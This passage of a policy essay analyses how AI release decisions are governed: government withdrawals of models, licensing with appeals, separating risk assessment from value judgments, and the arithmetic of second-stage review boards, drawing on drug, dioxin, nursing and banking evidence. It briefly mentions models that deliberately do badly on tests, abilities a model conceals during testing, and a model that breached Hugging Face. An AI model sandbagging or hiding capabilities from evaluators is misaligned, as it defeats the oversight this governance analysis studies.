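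Companies can exploit an informal system too. If a few phone calls to the White House can take a model off the market in a day, competitors have a reason to make them. Large firms also see the rules first. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. Developers about to publish a model's weights most need to know the rules, because they can't undo the release.

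Some of the secrecy is defensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn something useful. That doesn't justify withholding the threshold, the name of the official who decides, or a short statement of reasons afterwards. OpenAI publishes its definition of Critical hacking ability without revealing its tests, and a government could do the same. Instead, just before the June withdrawal, the administration reportedly told the Commerce-affiliated body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing reports on the models' capabilities (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

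Officials may not know enough to make the decision. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had hired none of the experts this work needs and had ended up with an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS quotes the remark from Politico). His criticism fits what happened on June 12 better than it fits the government as a whole. CAISI's evaluators were capable of testing Fable's safeguards, but the public record doesn't show that anyone asked them to before Lutnick sent the letter. More hiring wouldn't fix that, but it might help to require officials to get a finding from their own evaluators, within hours if necessary.

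Expertise is a harder problem in the longer run, because companies pay more than the government does and know their own models better. Anthropic has offered its technical staff and computing power to the government for testing. The offer is useful, but it leaves the regulator relying on the company it regulates.

Delay is another concern. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the new limits could slow American firms and give Chinese rivals an advantage. The delays so far have been short, at 18 days for Fable and 12 for GPT-5.6, though a permanent system would probably be slower once every large release had to go through it. Whether a delay is justified depends on whether it leads to better safeguards. Fable's delay produced a classifier against one bypass that, according to Anthropic's evidence, exposed nothing new.

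Most of these objections are to unlimited discretion. They would be weaker if the government acted under a statute, as many supporters of this view have always wanted.

### A license with published criteria and an appeal

The idea predates the 2026 interventions. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. After the events of June 2026, the Center for American Progress called for a more limited approach that would give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

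If the agency does nothing, a model stays unreleased under the proposals that require a license but stays on the market under those that give the agency a power to restrict. A power to restrict is easier on companies and on the hospitals in the invented case, but it suits only models that a company can still withdraw. A sensible law could require a license to publish the weights of a model above some capability threshold and rely on a power to restrict for the rest.

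Published criteria would have to state how much risk is acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this in 1986, when it set the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. A legislature could adopt a similar figure for AI, and the public could argue about it, but applying it would be much harder. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but the screeners' estimates in the invented case range from 1% to 15% on the same evidence. If the law allowed a 2% chance of catastrophe, the invented model's license would depend on which screener the agency believed. The Just Security article on the executive order favors compulsory review but admits that the comparison with medicines is imperfect, because a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula.

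A right of appeal would have made the biggest difference in June. Under American drug law, a company that the FDA turns down can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. AI developers may have a constitutional claim to something faster. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system for them. The Supreme Court set a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. A similar rule for AI could let Commerce withdraw a model at once, but require it to defend the withdrawal before a judge within, say, two weeks.

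Judges can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe better than the agency can, but they could check that the agency had asked its own evaluators, applied the published threshold and treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. These checks would catch much of what people feared in June.

If only companies can appeal, the courts will correct false refusals but not false approvals. An agency that loses in court only for being too strict will learn to approve more systems. Legislators who take the argument from consent seriously would therefore also let some of the people at risk, or a public advocate acting for them, challenge a license. Developers would dislike the added delay, and courts would have to keep these challenges short. But without them, the people who never chose the company's leaders would be the only ones unable to contest the decision.

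## Whether the technical question can be separated from the political one

If a law set a published risk limit, the agency's experts would only have to determine whether a model was under it. All four views rely on a similar division, in which specialists measure the danger and someone else decides how much of it to accept. But if specialists can't measure the danger without also judging how much is tolerable, they hold some political authority even if the rules give them none.

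### The 1983 case for drawing a line

American regulators faced this problem in the 1970s with chemicals suspected of causing cancer. After bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked for the study that became the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The Council distinguished risk assessment, which uses the available facts to define a hazard's effects on people's health, from risk management, which weighs the policy options, taking account of the assessment and of engineering, economic, social and political concerns. A technical screen and a final decision-maker divide a deployment decision in much the same way.

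The main reason for the distinction was credibility. If people suspect that the cost of banning a chemical influenced how an agency read the evidence, they stop trusting the assessment, and the decision may lose legitimacy even if the suspicion is wrong. An AI company has the same problem if outsiders think a launch date affected how its testers counted successful attacks.

The National Research Council acknowledged that risk assessment involves more than science. When data are missing, assessors have to make assumptions, such as how to infer a chemical's effect at low doses from its effect at high doses. Several assumptions may be scientifically respectable. The Council called the choice among them "risk assessment policy" to distinguish it from the choice of what to do about the chemical.

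The National Academies report rejected putting assessors and decision-makers in separate organizations, though an industry group and a bill in Congress had proposed moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that separating the staff kept policy concerns out of the science. Separation also had drawbacks, because assessors need to know which options are under consideration and decision-makers need to hear directly how weak the evidence is. In the report's view, the basic problem was sparse knowledge, which no reorganization would fix.

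It recommended better procedures instead. Before deciding, an agency should write an assessment that distinguishes its scientific basis from its policy basis. Independent scientists should review major assessments, but their criticism should not bind the agency. In an emergency, the agency could act first and submit its assessment promptly afterwards. Under that rule, the Commerce Department could still have forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12, but it would soon have had to give reviewers a written account of the danger.

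### How sure is sure enough

Thirty years earlier, the philosopher Richard Rudner had argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they stick to the science. He reasoned that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

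By this argument, testers who report that a model "has not crossed the threshold" have made a value judgment, whether or not they noticed.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. Evidence that is good enough for the monkeys may not be good enough for the children, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can't suit both. If the laboratory reports a probability, the doctor and the veterinarian can each decide according to what is at stake.

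The same would hold for an AI model. The probability that it can break into well-defended systems without help matters both when deciding whether to give vetted hospitals access and when deciding whether to publish its weights, but the two decisions call for different degrees of confidence.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 5%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, and so must again decide how sure is sure enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also acknowledged that, according to the leading school of statisticians at the time, in many cases nobody could justify any numerical probability.

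The objection is less damaging in practice than it looks, because assessors can also report how uncertain they are about their estimate. MacGillivray (2019) argues in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* that assessors can include their uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself, and say separately how much they expect new data to change it. The UN's climate panel already reports its confidence in this way.

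Another obstacle is that decision-makers often don't ask for probabilities. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that advisers must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. A company that asks its specialists to rate a model "High" or "Critical" has ruled out Jeffrey's solution of having them report only probabilities.

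### What the word "acceptable" implies

A little arithmetic shows how much a verdict adds to a measurement. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing a dangerous one costs H, and refusing to release brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

which is positive when p is below B/(B + H). This is the break-even probability. If B is 1 and H is 100, it is about 1%. If H is 1,000, it is about 0.1%.

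An assessor who finds a probability of 0.5% and reports that the risk is "acceptable" has chosen between those two values of H. The verdict is correct only if a catastrophe would be less than 199 times as bad as a safe release would be good, which no test of the model can establish.

In the invented case, where a catastrophe would cost $300 billion, the break-even probability is just under 1% if three months' delay costs $3 billion and about 9% if it costs $30 billion. The screen's best estimate of 5% lies between the two, so the recommendation depends on which cost of delay the screeners assume. An executive who receives only the recommendation to wait can't tell whether the screeners are worried about the model or just think delay is cheap.

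The formula also works only if one number, H, can capture how bad a catastrophe is. People who give extra weight to irreversible harm can use a larger H, but how much larger is another value judgment.

### Judgments inside the measurement

Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that values enter long before anyone turns a probability into a verdict, when scientists choose their methods, classify their evidence and interpret it. If she is right, having scientists report probabilities instead of verdicts would not keep values out of their work.

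Douglas's examples come from animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Researchers must decide how large a difference in cancer rates between exposed and unexposed rats counts as a real effect. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better study reduces both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

Counting tumors requires judgment. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to dioxin regulation. A pathologist re-examined its slides of rat livers for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980, and a team of seven did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three evaluations reached different counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists disagreed among themselves and settled cases by majority vote. Their evaluation led Maine to relax its rules. As Douglas points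 out, a pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless puts more of the risk of error on the public, while one who calls them all cancerous puts more on industry.

The results still needed interpreting. Rats on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more tumors than unexposed rats, which could mean that low doses are safe. But each group had only 50 rats, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer.

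AI testers face similar choices, such as whether to count it as a break-in when a model finds a flaw but needs a hint to exploit it. If two of the four break-ins in the invented case were like this, the score could be two or four. The number of trials matters too. If 100 attempts to get past a model's safeguards all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that it's below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. Whoever sets the testing budget therefore decides how large a weakness the tests could miss.

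MacGillivray replies that assessors needn't commit to one choice. They can use several models, vary the assumptions, and pass the full range of results to a decision analysis in which the values are explicit. He also questions what authority scientists have to settle such matters by their own values. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, answer that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method or general rule can resolve.

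MacGillivray's method works well for choices testers know they are making. Counting the borderline break-ins both ways takes almost no extra work, and a company should do it. But ten such choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the result, so testers still have to decide which ones to show the executive. They also can't vary an assumption they haven't noticed.

### Thresholds that call for judgment

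In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that its model had reached one of its thresholds had become more subjective than it would like. This is the situation Rudner described. The evidence didn't clearly show whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, so the answer depended partly on how much evidence the staff required, and that should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong.

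Anthropic gave a verdict anyway, but it published its sabotage report to avoid relying on the verdict alone. Version 3.0 of its policy moved even closer to Jeffrey's view by requiring reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models.

Even with better reporting, people can disagree about what a threshold means. One threshold in version 3.0 concerned AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power. The same test results could therefore put a model over the threshold on one reading but not the other.

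At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI has staff set a target for how well each safeguard should work, but it attaches no probability to "sufficiently minimize", so SAG decides how low the remaining risk must be. By the break-even formula, that decision requires some view of how the benefits compare with the possible harm, yet the benefits aren't on the list of things SAG considers. This weakens a main argument for executive control, that the executive receives only an estimate of the danger, because SAG's finding already includes a judgment about how much danger the benefits justify.

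OpenAI could ask SAG for only a probability and a range, and leave the chief executive to judge what is "sufficient". That would be a cleaner division, but if SAG reported only that the risk was 5%, the executive could release the model without contradicting the experts, because they would have made no recommendation. It would be better for SAG to report its probability first and then make a separate recommendation, stating how bad it assumed a catastrophe would be and how much it assumed the release was worth. An executive who disagreed would then have to say whether they disputed the probability or the value judgments.

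### Marginal risk needs a baseline

Specialists can try to estimate marginal risk, the danger that a release adds, but someone must first choose what to compare the release with.

OpenAI uses several baselines. For its High threshold on biological and chemical weapons, it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, it uses its own researchers in 2024 as the baseline. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges safeguards, it also considers the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and this baseline rises as rivals release more dangerous systems.

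The choice of baseline can change the risk estimate a lot. Suppose two companies have similar models. Releasing either one would create a 5% chance of catastrophe, and releasing both would create a 6% chance, because most attackers need only one model. If each company assumes the other will release, each finds that its own model adds only one percentage point. Both release, the total risk is 6%, and four of the six points appear in neither company's assessment. If they compare their models with 2021 instead, each must account for the full 5%. But once one model is out, stopping the other lowers the risk by only one point and deprives its users of all its benefits.

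A baseline that includes rivals is better for predicting what a single decision will change, while a fixed one is better for tracking total risk. The choice depends on whether a developer should be held responsible only for the difference it makes or also for its share of a danger that several companies create together, and testers have no special expertise in that question.

The dispute over Fable 5 may have been partly about the choice of baseline. Anthropic's baseline was what other models could already do, and if officials used a different one, both sides could have been right about the facts. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any report that relies on marginal risk, which at least puts the choice of baseline before people other than the testers.

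### Setting the limit beforehand

One proposed solution is for a political body, such as a legislature or an independent board, to set a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe in advance. If the limit were 0.1% and an assessor estimated the risk at 0.5%, the assessor would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, because a body with the authority to decide would already have done so in public.

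A fixed limit is right only for models with a typical benefit, though. If 0.1% is right for a model with a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 1,000, the limit for a model with ten times the benefit and the same possible harm should be about 1%. A legislature could set separate limits for different uses. It would also need separate limits for different sizes of catastrophe, since a 0.1% chance of killing thousands isn't equivalent to a 0.1% chance of killing millions.

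The repair is much weaker when nobody knows the probabilities well. In the dioxin dispute, American regulators already had a numerical limit for cancer-causing chemicals, an added lifetime risk of one in a million. To apply it, they had to know what tiny doses do. As Douglas explains, one respectable theory implied that any dose carries some risk, and another that there is no risk below a certain dose. The rat studies didn't provide enough evidence to choose between them. The political argument continued despite the limit, but now over a technical question that fewer people could follow.

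The problem is worse for AI catastrophes, which have no past cases to count. Suppose the limit is 2%, and the screeners in the invented case are unsure whether to believe an optimistic account of how attackers will behave, which implies a 1% risk, or a pessimistic one, which implies 15%. If they give the pessimistic account a 5% chance of being right, the average risk is 1.7% and the model passes. If they give it a 10% chance, the average is 2.4% and the model fails. The screeners have no test that can distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% one.

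A legislature could require a model to stay within the limit on every plausible account of its risks. The invented model would then fail, but so might almost any capable model, because someone can usually come up with a plausible account in which it is dangerous. Jeffrey discussed a similar rule, which is to make the worst possible outcome as mild as one can. He called it extreme pessimism as a general policy but thought it wise under some conditions, though he admitted that nobody had worked out which ones. Whether to judge a model by the average or the worst case is as much a political decision as where to set the limit.

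A limit can also require a measurement that nobody knows how to make. This caused one of the lapses in Anthropic's first-year review. Its policy set a sixfold "scaling buffer" as a safety margin, but Anthropic explained that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. The company sensibly relied on observation and rough predictions instead, but the figure in its policy was more precise than its techniques could support.

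The political body can improve on a limit alone by also setting rules for handling uncertainty. In 1983 the National Research Council recommended such rules, called "inference guidelines", which specify in advance what assessors should assume when the data don't settle a question. For AI, guidelines could cover how to count borderline results, how many trials to run, which baseline to use, and whose estimate to use when screeners disagree. OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for models that deliberately do badly on tests. As a precaution, it can assume that the model's ability is at the upper end of the range the valid results allow.

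MacGillivray accepts that default rules like these only move the value judgment from the analyst to the institution that writes them. But institutions have more time and authority to make it. When a company writes its own rules, as OpenAI did, the judgment moves only from the testers to their employer, so this approach works better when a government or an independent board writes the rules.

### Talking before and after the measurement

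In the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), a second committee criticized the usual practice of letting analysts finish their work and then hand officials a summary, because the analysts may have answered the wrong question. The EPA, for example, had spent $6 million on a 2,000-page reassessment of dioxin that didn't settle the science. Even a perfect answer would have covered only part of what officials needed to know to license an incinerator. The committee wanted analysts, decision-makers and the people affected to confer repeatedly, so that their discussions would shape the analysis and they could revisit the issues as results came in.

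The committee's examples include talks in 1992 and 1993 over chemicals that form when water companies disinfect drinking water. The negotiators found they knew too little about the quality of untreated water to set a lasting limit. They proposed a provisional limit and a rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data, and planned to reconsider the limit a few years later.

An AI company whose estimates range from 1% to 15% could similarly give a few hospitals supervised access to the hypothetical model, specify what it needs to learn from them, and set a date for a new decision. This would replace some of the guesswork with evidence, as long as the company can still withdraw the model.

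The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) notes that the 1996 report kept the distinction between assessment and management. But frequent exchange between assessors and managers is riskier inside an AI company than in a public negotiation. At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the advisers and could use each conversation to press them for a convenient answer.

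The two reports are compatible if executives are involved at the right times. Before testing, executives and screeners should discuss which questions matter, which baseline to use and what form the answer should take. Once the first results arrive, executives should stay out of the assessment until the screeners have put their finding in writing. The two groups should then talk again.

The early conversation also has to happen before the company has spent most of the money. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials postponed a definitive analysis of a hazardous waste incinerator until the operators could run test burns. According to the National Academies, some neighbors came to distrust the whole assessment because they feared that by then too much money would have been spent on the plant for the government to refuse it, whatever the tests found. A company that first discusses acceptable risk after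 an expensive training run gives people the same reason for distrust.

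## Whether a second stage catches errors or adds them

Screeners and decision-makers will still make mistakes even if they talk at the right times. A second stage can stop a dangerous system that the screen has passed, but it can also block a safe one. We can compare these two effects with simple arithmetic, at least if the stages make their mistakes independently and neither becomes less careful because of the other.

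### Two approvals, or either one

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this arithmetic in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares centralized and decentralized decision-making. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In what they called a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so an inventor turned down by one bank can try another.

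Let s be the probability that a stage passes a safe system and d the probability that it passes a dangerous one, with 1 standing for the screen and 2 for an independent board. The probabilities of release are then:

| Rule | Safe system | Dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | s₁ × s₂ | d₁ × d₂ |
| Either may approve | s₁ + s₂ − s₁ × s₂ | d₁ + d₂ − d₁ × d₂ |

Requiring both approvals makes every release less likely, so it reduces false approvals and adds false refusals. Accepting either approval does the reverse.

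Suppose developers propose releasing 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. The screen passes 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the dangerous ones. The board, which knows less about the technology, passes 90% of the safe systems and 50% of the dangerous ones.

| Rule | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems released | Safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 20 | 810 | 90 |
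| Board alone, ignoring the screen | 50 | 810 | 90 |
| Both must approve | 10 | 729 | 171 |
| Either may approve | 60 | 891 | 9 |

The board is much worse at detecting danger than the screen, but requiring its approval as well as the screen's halves the number of dangerous releases. Letting the board decide alone instead more than doubles the number. A chief executive with the final say would do just as badly if they judged danger no better than the board and ignored the screen's advice.

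A company is unlikely to let either stage approve a release by itself, but in an industry, one company can release a model without the others' approval. If five companies have equally dangerous models and each relies on an independent screen like this one, the chance that at least one releases is 67%. Adding the board at one company lowers that chance only to 63%.

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of the model, covering more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to work out how many managers had to agree on a purchase, and compared the stocks each fund bought with those it passed over. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as the model predicts. This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect,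 but not for its size at an AI company.

### What a second veto has to be worth

Compared with the screen alone, two approvals prevent 10 dangerous releases and block 81 more safe ones. If a safe release brings a benefit B and a dangerous one costs H, the second veto pays when 10 × H is greater than 81 × B. A dangerous release must therefore cost more than 8.1 times what a safe one brings. More generally, if q is the share of proposed systems that are dangerous, H/B must exceed

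(1 − q) × s₁ × (1 − s₂) / (q × d₁ × (1 − d₂))

The top line counts the safe systems that the board stops after they pass the screen, and the bottom line counts the dangerous ones.

The ratio of a catastrophe's cost to the cost of delay seems likely to exceed 8.1. In the invented case, a catastrophe would cost $300 billion, which is 10 times the high estimate of the cost of delay and 100 times the low one. But at a ratio of 100, even requiring two approvals is too lenient, because the 10 dangerous releases would cost more than the 729 safe ones brought in. With these error rates, the developers would do better to release nothing until they had better tests if the ratio were anywhere above 72.9.

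The break-even point also rises as dangerous systems become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the second veto would block 89 safe releases for each dangerous one it stopped. The veto would then be worthwhile in this invented case only if delay did little harm. Whether a second veto is worthwhile in practice depends heavily on the share of advanced AI systems that are dangerous, which nobody knows.

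A company could instead put the same effort into improving the screen. If better tests halved the screen's false approvals without making it refuse more safe systems, the screen alone would release 10 dangerous systems and 810 safe ones. That would be better than adding the board, however bad a catastrophe would be, and would avoid the board's 81 extra refusals. A board may still be worth having for other reasons, such as keeping revenue out of the decision.

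Additional judges can also decide by majority instead of each holding a veto. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their analysis to committees in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* and asked how many members should have to agree. Three independent screens, each as good as the one in the example, would release about 10 dangerous systems and 875 safe ones if they decided by majority. Four such screens with a veto each, as thezvi proposed for OpenAI, would stop practically every dangerous system but release only 590 of the 900 safe ones. The difficulty with majority voting is finding three competent teams that don't all make the same mistakes.

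### When both stages rely on the same tests

The calculation assumes that a dangerous system that has wrongly passed the screen is no more likely than any other dangerous system to be approved by the board. That's hard to believe if the board works from the screen's report, because an ability that a model conceals during testing is also hidden from anyone who relies on the results.

The board's value depends on how it handles the 20 dangerous systems that the screen has already passed. Suppose it stops only 5 of them instead of 10, because the results look as reassuring to the directors as they did to the testers. If it still blocks 81 safe systems for its own reasons, the break-even ratio doubles to 16.2. If it stops none of the 20, blocking those 81 has no benefit. A board that always follows the screen avoids blocking those safe systems, but its approval then adds only false reassurance.

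Hospitals offer much better evidence than AI companies do on whether a second check catches errors, because many of them require two nurses to check certain drugs. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial published by Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs through two-hour simulations with planted medication errors. Each pair tried both single checking, where one nurse checked alone, and double checking, where both nurses checked separately.

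Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If the nurses' misses had been unrelated and they had worked as hard in pairs as alone, both would have missed only about 11% of the errors (34% of 34%), and double checks would have caught about 89%. The actual gain from double checking was therefore roughly half the predicted gain. Some errors are presumably hard for anyone to spot, and some nurses did worse when they knew a colleague was also checking.

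On real wards, the checks were rarely independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but the nurses checked independently in only 36 cases. In nearly all the others, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check. Where double-checking was required, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Where it was optional, nurses who double-checked made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

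*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) also found that pairs were less accurate when they checked together than when they checked independently. The 198 participants looked for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. They were also less accurate on tasks that required critical analysis, which makes up nearly all of a safety case review, than on simple matching.

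OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed some models, so it doesn't simply follow the company's briefings, but nobody outside the company knows whether those models were dangerous. A committee that shared OpenAI's low estimate of the model that breached Hugging Face would probably not have asked for monitoring either. A board needs its own evidence, such as tests by assessors who report to it directly, if its mistakes are to differ from the screen's. It can also write down its own view of the raw results before it reads the screen's recommendation, which takes little effort.

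### A screen that expects someone else to decide

Suppose the screeners skip some slow, tedious tests because the board will look at the system too. They still pass 90% of safe systems, but now pass 40% of dangerous ones instead of 20%. Requiring both approvals then releases 20 dangerous systems and 729 safe ones. The careful screen alone released the same number of dangerous systems and 81 more safe ones.

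This failure would be hard for people inside the process to notice. The board now stops 20 dangerous systems instead of 10, so its record looks twice as good, but only because more dangerous systems reach it.

Psychologists call this kind of slackening "social loafing". In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people do several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system for failures. Some did the checking alone and others shared it with a partner. Those who shared it and expected only the team to be evaluated made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures. Their combined results were no better than one person's. An effect that size would be enough to produce the relaxed screen in the example, because a screen that normally catches 80% of dangerous systems would catch 60% if it found a quarter fewer.

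Loafing isn't inevitable, though. People who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as well as those working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

Experience seems to matter too. In the 2026 nursing trial, nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Double-checking gave them no significant improvement over a single check, but it raised the share of errors that experienced nurses caught from 63.2% to 82.5%. An AI company can't assume that its senior screeners would perform like the experienced nurses, since few of them have cleared more than a handful of models this dangerous.

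Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. The case for dropping them rests partly on staff time, because each check takes several minutes and a large hospital gives thousands of doses a day. That part of the argument barely applies to AI releases, where a few weeks of a board's time matter little compared with what is at stake.

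### Formal and real authority

Screeners may also put in less effort for a reason unrelated to sharing the work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who has the right to decide but knows little about the options will usually accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

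In their model, both people can work to find out which project is best, and they don't want quite the same thing. The boss learns the answer with probability E and then chooses without needing the subordinate's advice. Otherwise the boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The subordinate chooses an effort e, which is the probability of becoming informed, so that

(1 − E) × b = g′(e)

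Here b is what the subordinate gains from getting their preferred project, and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. The subordinate's effort matters only when the boss doesn't know enough to decide alone, so it is worth less when the boss knows enough more often. If the cost of effort grows with its square, raising E, the chance that the boss knows enough, from 20% to 60% halves the subordinate's effort.

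A screener who spends three months finding a flaw and then sees the chief executive release the model anyway has less reason to put as much effort into the next review. Frequent overrides therefore reduce the information that later decisions depend on, even if each override was sensible at the time. Screeners might also change what they report, which is a separate problem. Similarly, in the simulation of NASA's technical authority by Leveson and colleagues, the authority could lose standing, and the risk then rose.

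More checking doesn't always discourage people. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as bad behavior, such as embezzlement, and closer monitoring makes people behave better. A screen's work includes both kinds of case. Skipping a required test is plainly wrong, so a board can audit for that as strictly as it likes. But thinking of a new way to misuse a model takes initiative, and the screen will probably show less of it if the board habitually overrides the screen's judgment.

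An executive can accept the screeners' estimate of the danger and still release the model because the benefits are worth the risk. Such an override probably discourages screeners less than dismissing their estimate would, because their work still shaped the decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can keep subordinates motivated by building a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, but this helps little when every decision concerns a possible catastrophe.

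The opposite danger is that the decision-maker has too little time to disagree. In the model, the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the boss is to approve it after a cursory look. A board that first sees an AI system two days before launch has only formal authority over the release, and whoever wrote the briefing effectively makes the decision.

All this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that systematic evidence about real authority is hard to gather. The subordinate in their model also works to get a favorite project approved, whereas many people who test AI systems do it because they're worried about the systems. Those people may work just as hard after being overridden, or they may resign.

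### A bank that gave its risk managers the last word

The best field evidence for a second stage comes from mortgage lending. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers had incentives to lend as much as possible. They could approve safer applications themselves, but riskier ones went to a risk manager on a fixed salary, who made the final decision. If too many loans went bad, the bank blamed risk management.

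Borrowers who needed a risk manager's approval were riskier to start with, so a simple comparison of default rates would be misleading. Berg compared loans just on either side of the bank's threshold and also used a change in May 2009, when the bank began sending more applications to risk managers. Berg found with both methods that involving risk managers cut defaults by more than half. In one group of borrowers with similar credit ratings, 5.26% defaulted when the loan was worth less than the home and a loan officer could approve it alone. Only 1.77% defaulted when the loan was worth more than the home and needed a risk manager's approval.

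The risk managers never spoke to the borrowers and worked from the loan officers' documents, so they had no better information, but they did have different incentives. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared them to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints and whose presence alone kept weak candidates from coming forward. A second stage can therefore make the people at the first stage more careful. Shared evidence is also less of a problem when the people at the first stage are biased than when they are mistaken, because an unbiased reader can see what the file already shows.

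This supports an independent board more than executive control. At the bank, people who wanted to lend went first and people who worried about losses decided. OpenAI's 2025 procedure reverses this order, so the person with commercial reasons to launch decides last. An executive at the second stage might correct a first-stage screen that is too cautious, but is poorly positioned to correct one that is too lenient.

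The study reveals much less about false refusals, because nobody can observe whether the applicants whom risk managers turned down would have repaid. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, partly because they had implicitly committed to accepting a certain share.

### Decisions that are rare

A bank can count loan defaults within two years, and a hospital can observe thousands of doses in a few months. An AI company makes perhaps a few decisions a year about models that could cause a catastrophe, and conditions change each time. It can't learn its false approval rate from experience, so the break-even formula is more useful for exposing people's assumptions than for calculating an answer.

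Rarity probably helps, because a board is less likely to sign off out of habit on its third model of the year than a nurse on the thirtieth dose of a shift. But rarity also hurts. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a laboratory study from Berlin, found that people who shared a monitoring task were more prone to miss unexpected failures, and a catastrophic flaw is quite likely to be unexpected. Laboratory studies may also understate loafing. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, an article on another experiment, Cymek called the laboratory setting the main limitation, and the researchers noted that participants know someone is watching them.

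Individual feedback, the remedy that worked in Berlin, is hard to provide when disasters are rare. Most models that screeners wrongly clear will cause no catastrophe, so the screeners will conclude that they were right.

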